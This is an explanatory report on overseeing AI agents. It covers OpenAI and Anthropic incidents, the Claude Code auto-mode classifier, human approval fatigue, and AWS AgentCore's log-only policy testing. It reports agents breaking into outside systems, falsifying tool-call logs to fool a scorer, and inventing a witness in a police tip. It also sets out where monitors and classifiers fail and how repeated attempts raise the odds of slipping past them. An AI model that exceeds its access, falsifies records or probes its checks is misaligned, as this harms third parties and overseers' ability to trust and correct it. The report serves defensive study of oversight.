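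The pause rule changes what happens when staff are uncertain. On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need convincing evidence that the alert was false before letting it continue. This will delay some legitimate experiments, but the delays should be tolerable if serious alerts are as rare as they were among the coding agents, where even moderate alerts came to about seven a day. The EU AI Act also requires monitoring and, in certain cases, suspending use, though it applies to organisations that deploy high-risk systems.

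OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is judging in hindsight, after improving its ability to detect this particular kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the responders on 27 June had two weeks to act.

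Two other safeguards might have made the break-in less likely. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the models the same instructions and surrounding software as its commercial coding agent, and the models attacked systems outside the test less than 1% as often. OpenAI also had a second model review the recorded tool calls. The commercial agent can use the same kind of review to check risky calls before they run. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it reviewed. Neither experiment shows how agents would have responded to being blocked, and these agents were unusually persistent.

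### Can the logs be trusted?

A monitor that reads logs after the event depends on those logs being accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified tool calls, so the record showed one command when the computer had run another. All the falsifications found were small trials and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

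The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check the records for cheating. The researchers saw no case in which an agent tampered with a record to deceive people, but a record falsified to win a higher score will mislead a human reader too. The agents also didn't seem interested in falsifying their chains of thought, which is one reason the investigation could establish so much about their motives. A company cannot count on future agents to leave that evidence intact.

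The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the records that OpenAI gave them. The reports may describe different runs or different copies of the logs, but neither confirms this. The independent researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

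The independent investigation also shows how much work reading logs on this scale takes. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied for free. They found errors in the model's analysis that they had missed at first, and they expect others remain. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

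### The transcripts Anthropic did not search

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. As in OpenAI's case, the company had deliberately left off the models' usual cyber safeguards.

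Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test sessions in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it had an AI agent help with the search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this approach missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

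That incident went undiscovered for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the transcript throughout. A better monitor would not have helped, because nobody had run the monitor on that transcript. OpenAI had a similar gap when it monitored coding agents closely and research agents less so. A company needs to know both which of its agents the monitor doesn't cover and how well the monitor performs on the sessions it does cover.

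Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, particularly because the search found the known cases, but four cases are too few to give a useful estimate of how many such a search would miss.

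Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of such models and paused some training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had meanwhile reported another incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

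Outsiders have struggled to find out how common such events are. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested or told him how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year.

### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents that it considered much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds: Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a fee or special access, and got around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal effects,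 and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that one case involved visa forms.

The incident in Stan's title began with an automated exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although it had seen nobody and the page contained no description.

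Anthropic's instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A person would probably see that inventing a witness in a murder case is destructive, but the model had to make that judgement, and no software checked its decision before the form reached the police website. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had no policy on forms, only instructions to the model.

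Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police date the tip to 18 July and say it went to a spam folder. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), though that date is less well documented than the others. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* says the company told the police on 7 October, two days before it published its report. If all three dates are right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

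The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so the police did not pass it on to investigators. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in stopping it. If a detective had read the tip the next morning, the department could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned someone who lived on the street that Claude named.

The discovery date also suggests that searching old logs for one known kind of misconduct can miss another kind in the same logs. On 9 September, Anthropic published the results of a search through 481 million transcripts. That search was for break-ins, and the tip seems to have been discovered only afterwards.

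Anthropic found that its monitoring was too slow and responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Organisations usually monitor first and block once they trust the rule, whereas Anthropic blocked all access while it improved its monitoring. The block is crude because it also stops tests that need the internet for harmless reasons, but it doesn't require Anthropic to predict which form or website will cause the next problem.

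The US government has responded as well. According to Stan, the White House now requires disclosure of such incidents.

### How fast a late check must be

These cases make it possible to state when monitoring can prevent harm. Let *d* be the time from the first warning sign in the logs until someone notices it, *r* the further time until someone stops the agent, and *h* the time from the same warning sign until the harm becomes irreversible. Monitoring prevents the harm only if

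d + r < h

If an organisation only records breaches and nobody is ready to stop the agent, *r* has no upper limit, and even instant detection prevents nothing.

For the false tip, *h* was close to zero. The first clear sign of trouble was the text Claude typed into the form, and the police received it moments later. After that, Anthropic could only warn the police that the tip was false. Prompt monitoring would still have been useful, because a phone call the same evening would have prevented most of the possible harm.

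The Hugging Face case is more complicated because there were several warning signs, and the diagnosis depends on which one starts the clock. If the clock starts on 8 July, when agents reached the internet after the restart, *h* was about 76 hours, the time until the first confidential data left Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI took more than 11 days to notice the activity and begin stopping the tests. If the clock starts at the alert on 27 June, detection was quick and two weeks remained before the data left, but nobody stopped the agents, so the failure was entirely in *r*.

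OpenAI's new targets allow about an hour between a monitor flagging a serious concern and the decision to pause. That is easily fast enough for a warning sign that appears three days before the harm, but it would be too slow if the first sign were the attack itself. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential data three minutes after an agent uploaded a file designed to extract it. Less than half an hour later, working credentials were on the agents' message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them.

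The hour also starts only when the monitor reads the log. The system OpenAI described in March waited for a session to end. That delay matters little in a ten-minute session, but some of the agents in the ExploitGym runs had enough computing budget to continue for days. A monitor that waits for such an agent to finish may start reading after the damage is done.

Some harms are also easier to reverse than others. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and had already replaced two when OpenAI called, but it could not take back any private code or data that someone had copied. An organisation may therefore be able to rely on monitoring after the fact for some types of action but not others.

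An organisation can sometimes change *h*. If the online shop from the earlier example sends refunds at once, a manager who reads the log each evening cannot stop a mistaken payment of 900 dollars. If the shop holds all refunds until midnight, the same evening check lets the manager cancel it. The customer waits a few hours longer, but the manager can review the agent's decision before the money leaves. Anthropic could likewise have held each web form submission until a person or a program had reviewed it.

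When nobody can add such a delay and the harm follows within seconds, the check has to come before the action. One option, which Anthropic now uses in Claude Code, is a classifier that checks each proposed tool call and can block it.

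## Claude Code: from human approval to automatic blocking

Claude Code edits files on a developer's computer and runs shell commands, which can start programs, delete data or send it over the internet. At first, Anthropic relied on the developer to check these actions in advance. It has since given most of that work to a classifier and published data on how well people and the classifier do it.

### Approval prompts and the ways around them

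Claude Code originally required approval before every file change and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). This protected developers who read each request, but nobody could leave a long task running unattended.

Developers could reduce the prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing rules that allow certain commands, or running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where commands can do little damage. A sandbox takes work to maintain because the developer must configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option turns off almost all the prompts.

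Claude Code now has six permission modes, listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves; edits wait until the developer approves a plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything, if the classifier doesn't block it |
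| Don't ask | Only actions the developer approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no classifier |

Many developers made little use of permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed every shell command. Another 43% let the agent run any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost as much.

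The 97% figure does not prove that people are careless, because nearly all the commands may have been safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Finding out whether people miss dangerous commands requires showing them some, which Anthropic later did.

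### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user intended.

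In auto mode, a proposed action goes through up to three steps:

1. The software applies the developer's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action through. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. If no rule applies, the agent can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks. Developers can review these edits later through version control, which records every change.
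3. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. It also does not see what the tools return, so instructions that an attacker hides in a web page don't reach it directly. If those instructions lead the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier still sees a tool call that the user never asked for.

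Under this design, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the tool results to the input, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When the input was only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

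OpenAI's monitor for coding agents does nearly the opposite, reading the agent's reasoning after the session. Anthropic regards the two kinds of check as complementary. Checking actions may catch a model that hides its intentions but proposes something that breaks a rule, and reading the reasoning may be the only way to detect a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps.

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. A fast filter, which Anthropic tells to err towards blocking, answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags the action, the model looks again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic's tests before the March release show what the second stage gains and loses:

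| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real overeager cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real incidents. That is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so at least some people do read the prompts.

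In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then tries a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The request is related to the force push but doesn't authorise it.

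### What it blocks, and what happens next

Most of the default rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, use code or credentials from sources the user hasn't approved, or skip review on shared systems. In one session at Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Auto mode stopped the attempt and asked the user what to do. In another session, auto mode stopped commands that would have ended processes on about 2,000 pods and shut down AI training jobs.

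A user can lift many of these blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. According to Anthropic's current documentation, permission to force-push, for example, must name the branch. Anthropic's August figures don't include a new miss rate for the real overeager cases, so it's unclear how much this requirement has helped.

Users can also state restrictions in the conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so it can lose a restriction when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that needs a guarantee. Kaptein and colleagues make a similar distinction between a policy and an instruction in a prompt.

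When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason. In Anthropic's original design, Claude is also told to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The developer gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. A false positive therefore usually requires one more attempt and doesn't end the session.

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses and the approval prompts return. It resumes if the developer approves the action in question. Without such a limit, a persistent agent could keep trying until something got through. If the classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 30% after three attempts (1 − 0.89³) and about 90% after twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier's input includes the earlier ones,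 but the risk still grows with the number of tries.

The limit gives less protection when nobody is present to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few false positives from ending an overnight job, but it also removes the automatic stop from the sessions with the least supervision.

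If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, a developer working in a terminal has two minutes to respond before Claude Code refuses the deletion. The time limit keeps the agent from waiting indefinitely for an answer.

Auto mode warns as well as blocks. A separate program scans web pages, files and other tool results for hidden instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before Claude reads the results. When Claude delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the task before it starts and can stop it. The classifier also checks the finished work, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the report.

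### From preview to default in five months

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers. At the time, Anthropic advised developers to use it in isolated environments. The mode reached the individual Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and became generally available on 10 July.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that the change took effect on 14 August. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review it.

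That exception has since ended for Claude Code. Anthropic extended the default to interactive sessions "on every plan and provider", according to its release notes for 28 September. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, though their developers can switch. Administrators at other organisations can choose a different default or remove auto mode.

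On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some sessions that a program starts without a person present, mainly those running through outside cloud providers. On 16 October, it returned them to manual mode, in which the software refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the equivalent option is called "Automatically approve". Staff on Team and Enterprise accounts can use it unless an account owner removes it.

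### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To justify the August change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

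People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. Requiring the person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share by only 0.6 percentage points and brought back every prompt.

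The table also shows that people did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped about 15% of the commands it blocked but only six of the 116 it allowed (5%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, so adding a second reviewer helps less than that reviewer's overall success rate suggests.

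People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have included a larger share of people who clicked quickly.

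Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even early in a session people approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions or more breaks might bring reviewers back to rejecting 17% of these commands, still far fewer than the classifier blocks. Perhaps the testers arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", did not recognise the danger, or did not care what happened to code that wasn't theirs.

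Real developers may be more careful than the testers, because an agent could delete a month of their code, while a tester loses nothing if it deletes a practice project. But the testers also had a reason to be careful, since they knew someone was judging them. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

The inserted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch, because it compares each action with the user's request and these commands did not arise from the task. Real overeager actions look more like sensible problem-solving, and the March version missed 17% of them.

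The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false positive rate from March suggests that Anthropic's classifier is far from blocking everything, but that rate comes from an earlier version and from the company's own staff, whose work may differ from its customers'.

Anthropic designed the study, makes the product and benefits when customers let agents work longer. It reports that customer teams that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But the classifier stopped more than six times as many commands as the testers did, and a modest bias in the study would not reverse a gap that large. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier is better than people who click through prompts. It is much weaker evidence about developers who read every command, and Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that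 auto mode is "arguably a regression" for those developers.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, starting with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. These sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

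Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The sessions involved real projects, so this comparison avoids the problem of testers with no stake in the code.

It has a different weakness, because nobody assigned users to a mode. Those who chose auto mode while it was still optional may have been more experienced, or may have given the agent safer tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose ten sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag 160 sessions in manual mode and 420 in auto mode. The rates among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the figures support its case only weakly.

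### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, spent two weeks testing whether the classifier would notice attacks. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones and advice on how to stop them. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

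Apollo then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks Anthropic had studied. If the original classifier also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the improved one would miss about 8% of them.

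The classifier improved on unseen attacks, so Anthropic did more than fit the classifier to Apollo's examples. Neither percentage predicts how often the classifier fails in ordinary work, because Apollo built the attacks to find its weaknesses.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in July. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models accounted for nearly all of that protection. OpenAI's automatic reviewer made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. With full access, 19.03% of attacks on that model succeeded, compared with 5.83% when the reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

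The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that automatic checks are better than constant prompts. But he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the package's tests. The command looks routine, but the downloaded program steals the user's data.

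Claude Code blocks some commands that download and run code, but developers routinely run such commands for legitimate reasons, and the classifier cannot always predict what an unfamiliar program will do. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. A sandbox can restrict that access even when the classifier is wrong, and developers can use both.

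### How agents can weaken their overseers

Anthropic treats approval fatigue mainly as a reason to replace the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them, and that approval fatigue is one symptom of this larger problem.

A person using an agent has to get work done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the interface presents each step in the order that suits the agent. To judge a command, the person has to remember what the agent has already done and know what it plans to do next. Under that load, people take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

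The damage may last beyond one session. Users may lose practice, as Bainbridge described, and beginners may never learn a task well enough to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident, simple summaries that discourage scrutiny.

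The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about tiredness within a session. The experiment doesn't test the claim about lost skills, which would require following developers for months, and the feedback loop remains a hypothesis. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on studies of automation, medicine and chatbots, but contains no experiment with agents.

Some of their remedies make people think before they approve. For example, the reviewer might write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or explain which assumption an approval depends on. Others save attention for the decisions that need it, by setting limits within which an agent can work alone, using software for routine checks and presenting related changes together. Employers can also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have staff do some tasks without AI, and stop rewarding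 reviewers for how much output they approve.

Another group measures how well people review. An employer can check whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or plant known errors in the agent's work and see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better. Users may also dislike tools that slow them down.

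Some people object that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the proposed remedies would help enough. No one has yet tested any of them the way Anthropic tested its classifier.

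### Which decisions to leave to people

The two positions partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues' list includes automatic checks and limits on what an agent can do alone, and auto mode provides both. It adds a check to the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, which previously had none.

But auto mode gives developers fewer occasions to follow what the agent is doing, and it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. When the prompts return after three blocks, the developer may have to judge a risky command in a session that has run unwatched for hours. Unlike a routine prompt, the repeated blocks are a sign that something is wrong, but the developer may know too little about the session to tell what.

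This is a problem for Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice makes sense, because a classifier that misses even a few per cent of dangerous actions will eventually allow one, and some mistakes are too serious to accept. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were not yet tired, so an occasional prompt will not be enough if people respond as the testers did.

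Claude Code already has some features that could help. A developer can write an ask rule that brings up a prompt for a certain command, even in auto mode, and let the classifier handle the rest. Auto mode also blocks actions such as production deployments, which put new code into live use, by default. To lift such a block in the conversation, the developer has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, which takes more thought than clicking "yes". But the developer can also approve a blocked action from the list with one click.

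A company that wants to keep manual review could test how well its staff do it by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous command that never runs. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large version of this planted-error test, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The company's developers would be working on their own code, with their own jobs at stake. If they stop most of the planted commands, the interruptions are probably justified, but if they stop only one in seven, as the testers did, the company should not count their approval as a safeguard.

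## Amazon's log-only mode: testing a rule before it blocks

Anthropic tested its classifier on real and invented actions before making it the default. A company that writes its own rules for agents also needs to know what those rules will block. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a tool for testing them on live traffic. The tool is part of Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, and became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

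### How AgentCore judges a tool call

Agents on AgentCore can reach their tools through a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent's code. The gateway sends each tool call to a policy engine, which holds the company's rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Hidden instructions in a web page may change which tool calls an agent makes, but they don't change the rules at the gateway. The gateway can't check calls that reach the payment system by another route.

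Companies can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language, or describe them in English. If they use English, the software drafts the Cedar version and checks for rules that are too broad, too strict or impossible to satisfy, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

The engine combines the rules in a fixed way:

1. If no rule matches the call, the engine denies it.
2. If any "forbid" rule matches, the engine denies the call, even if other rules permit it.
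3. If at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, the engine allows the call.

AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of an agent that asks to refund 450 dollars on an order. The gateway takes the caller's identity from a digital token, and the tool's name and the amount from the call. One rule permits the user "refund-agent" to issue refunds of less than 500 dollars. The user, the tool and the amount all match, and no rule forbids the call, so the refund goes ahead. A refund of exactly 500 dollars would fail, because the rule permits only smaller amounts.

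A cap can therefore work without any rule that forbids large refunds. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the only rule permits refunds under 1,000 dollars. The engine allows a test refund of 500 dollars and denies one of 2,000 because no rule permits it. A company could block the same refunds by permitting all refunds and forbidding those of 1,000 dollars or more, but the two versions behave differently in log-only mode.

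### Rules that use scores or past actions

Some rules need more than the details of a single call. Since June 2026, AgentCore rules have been able to use Bedrock Guardrails, which are classifiers that look for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A guardrail returns a confidence score, and the company sets the threshold above which the rule applies. Unlike a 500-dollar cap, this threshold has no obvious value, so the company has to find one by testing.

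Other rules depend on what the agent has already done. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that count earlier actions, add up amounts or require a previous approval. The online shop could use such a rule to limit the total refunded to one customer and catch an agent that pays 450 dollars twice.

The protection has gaps because the rule checks only actions from the same session, going back at most 24 hours. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session's ID, and a new ID starts a new count, so two payments in different sessions would each count as the first.

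### One rule or the whole engine

AgentCore has two settings called LOG_ONLY. One applies to a single rule and the other to the whole engine, so a company that confuses them could stop all its rules from blocking anything.

If a company puts a single rule in log-only mode, the engine evaluates it on every call but leaves it out of the decision, while the active rules can still block calls. If the company puts the whole engine in log-only mode, the gateway ignores all the engine's decisions, including those based on active rules.

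| | Engine enforces | Engine in log-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rule is active | The rule can block calls | The engine only logs what the rule would do |
| Rule is in log-only mode | The engine only logs what the rule would do | The engine only logs what the rule would do |

The engine-wide log-only setting is useful when a company first connects an engine to agents that are already working. The engine denies anything that no rule permits, so if it enforced from the first day, a missing permission would stop legitimate work. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing in log-only mode before enforcement to avoid such denials. Once the engine is enforcing, the log-only setting for single rules is the safer way to try a new rule.

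A company also has to collect the results in a usable form. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, an engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes trying the engine-wide setting in December 2025, before the general release. The ordinary logs did not show which calls the rules would have allowed or denied, so the engineer used traces, detailed records of how the system handled each request. AWS now also publishes counts for log-only rules, but a company still has to enable tracing to look at individual calls.

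### What counts as a decision flip

A log-only rule can match a call even when enforcing the rule would not change the outcome. If the shop already forbids refunds above 500 dollars, a new rule against refunds above 800 dollars will match a 900-dollar refund that the engine would deny anyway.

AgentCore therefore keeps two counts, which AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* defines. Matches are the calls to which the log-only rule applied. Decision flips are the calls for which the engine's answer would have changed if that rule had been active. Whether a match is also a flip depends on the type of rule and on what the active rules decided:

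| Decision of the active rules | A log-only permit matches | A log-only forbid matches |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No flip | Flip to deny |
| Deny, because no rule permits the call | Flip to allow | No flip |
| Deny, because a rule forbids the call | No flip | No flip |

The table shows how a company could misread a count of zero flips. Suppose the shop has an active rule that permits all refunds, and an employee tries to add a cap by writing a second rule that permits refunds under 500 dollars. In log-only mode, the new rule matches most refunds but flips none, because the first rule already allows them. If the employee sees zero flips and promotes the rule, 900-dollar refunds still go out. To impose the cap, the shop must add a rule that forbids large refunds or remove the one that permits them all.

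AgentCore compares each log-only rule with the active rules but not with other log-only rules. Suppose the shop wants its agent to start issuing store credit, up to 200 dollars. The shop writes one rule that permits store credit and another that forbids amounts over 200 dollars, and puts both in log-only mode. When the agent proposes a credit of 300 dollars, the engine denies it because no active rule permits store credit. AgentCore records no flip for the forbid rule, since the call was already denied. Once the permit rule is active, enforcing the forbid rule would block such calls, so the shop should test the forbid rule again at that point.

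Adding up the flips of several rules can also overstate their effect. If two log-only rules would each block the same refund, both record a flip, but the customer would lose only one refund.

### Promotion and demotion

Promoting a rule takes one command, which changes its mode from LOG_ONLY to ACTIVE and keeps its name, identity and content. The change takes effect within a few seconds. The company can demote the rule in the same way and keep collecting its results, without deleting and recreating it.

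Switching a rule to log-only mode relaxes control only if the rule forbids something. A permit rule in log-only mode no longer permits anything, so the switch can block more calls. In AWS's tutorial, the refund tool depends on a single permit rule. If someone put that rule in log-only mode to lift the $1,000 cap while the engine was enforcing, the engine would deny every refund, even one for $5. The company could relax the cap safely by raising the amount in the rule or adding a broader permit first.

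In another AWS example, a company tests a guardrail rule with a threshold of 0.7, then lowers the threshold to 0.65 in the same command that promotes the rule. The lower threshold blocks more calls, and the flip count from the test does not include those that scored between 0.65 and 0.7. It would be safer to test the rule again in log-only mode at the new threshold, then promote it unchanged. A company could also test several thresholds at once by running a log-only copy of the rule for each, since the engine evaluates each copy separately.

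Adding or updating a rule that depends on past actions ends the open sessions on that rule's engine. Calls in those sessions then fail until the software starts a new session with an empty history. Promoting a rule counts as an update, so it is likely to interrupt agents in the middle of a task. An agent that had already refunded 400 dollars would start its new session with a refund total of zero.

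### What zero flips proves

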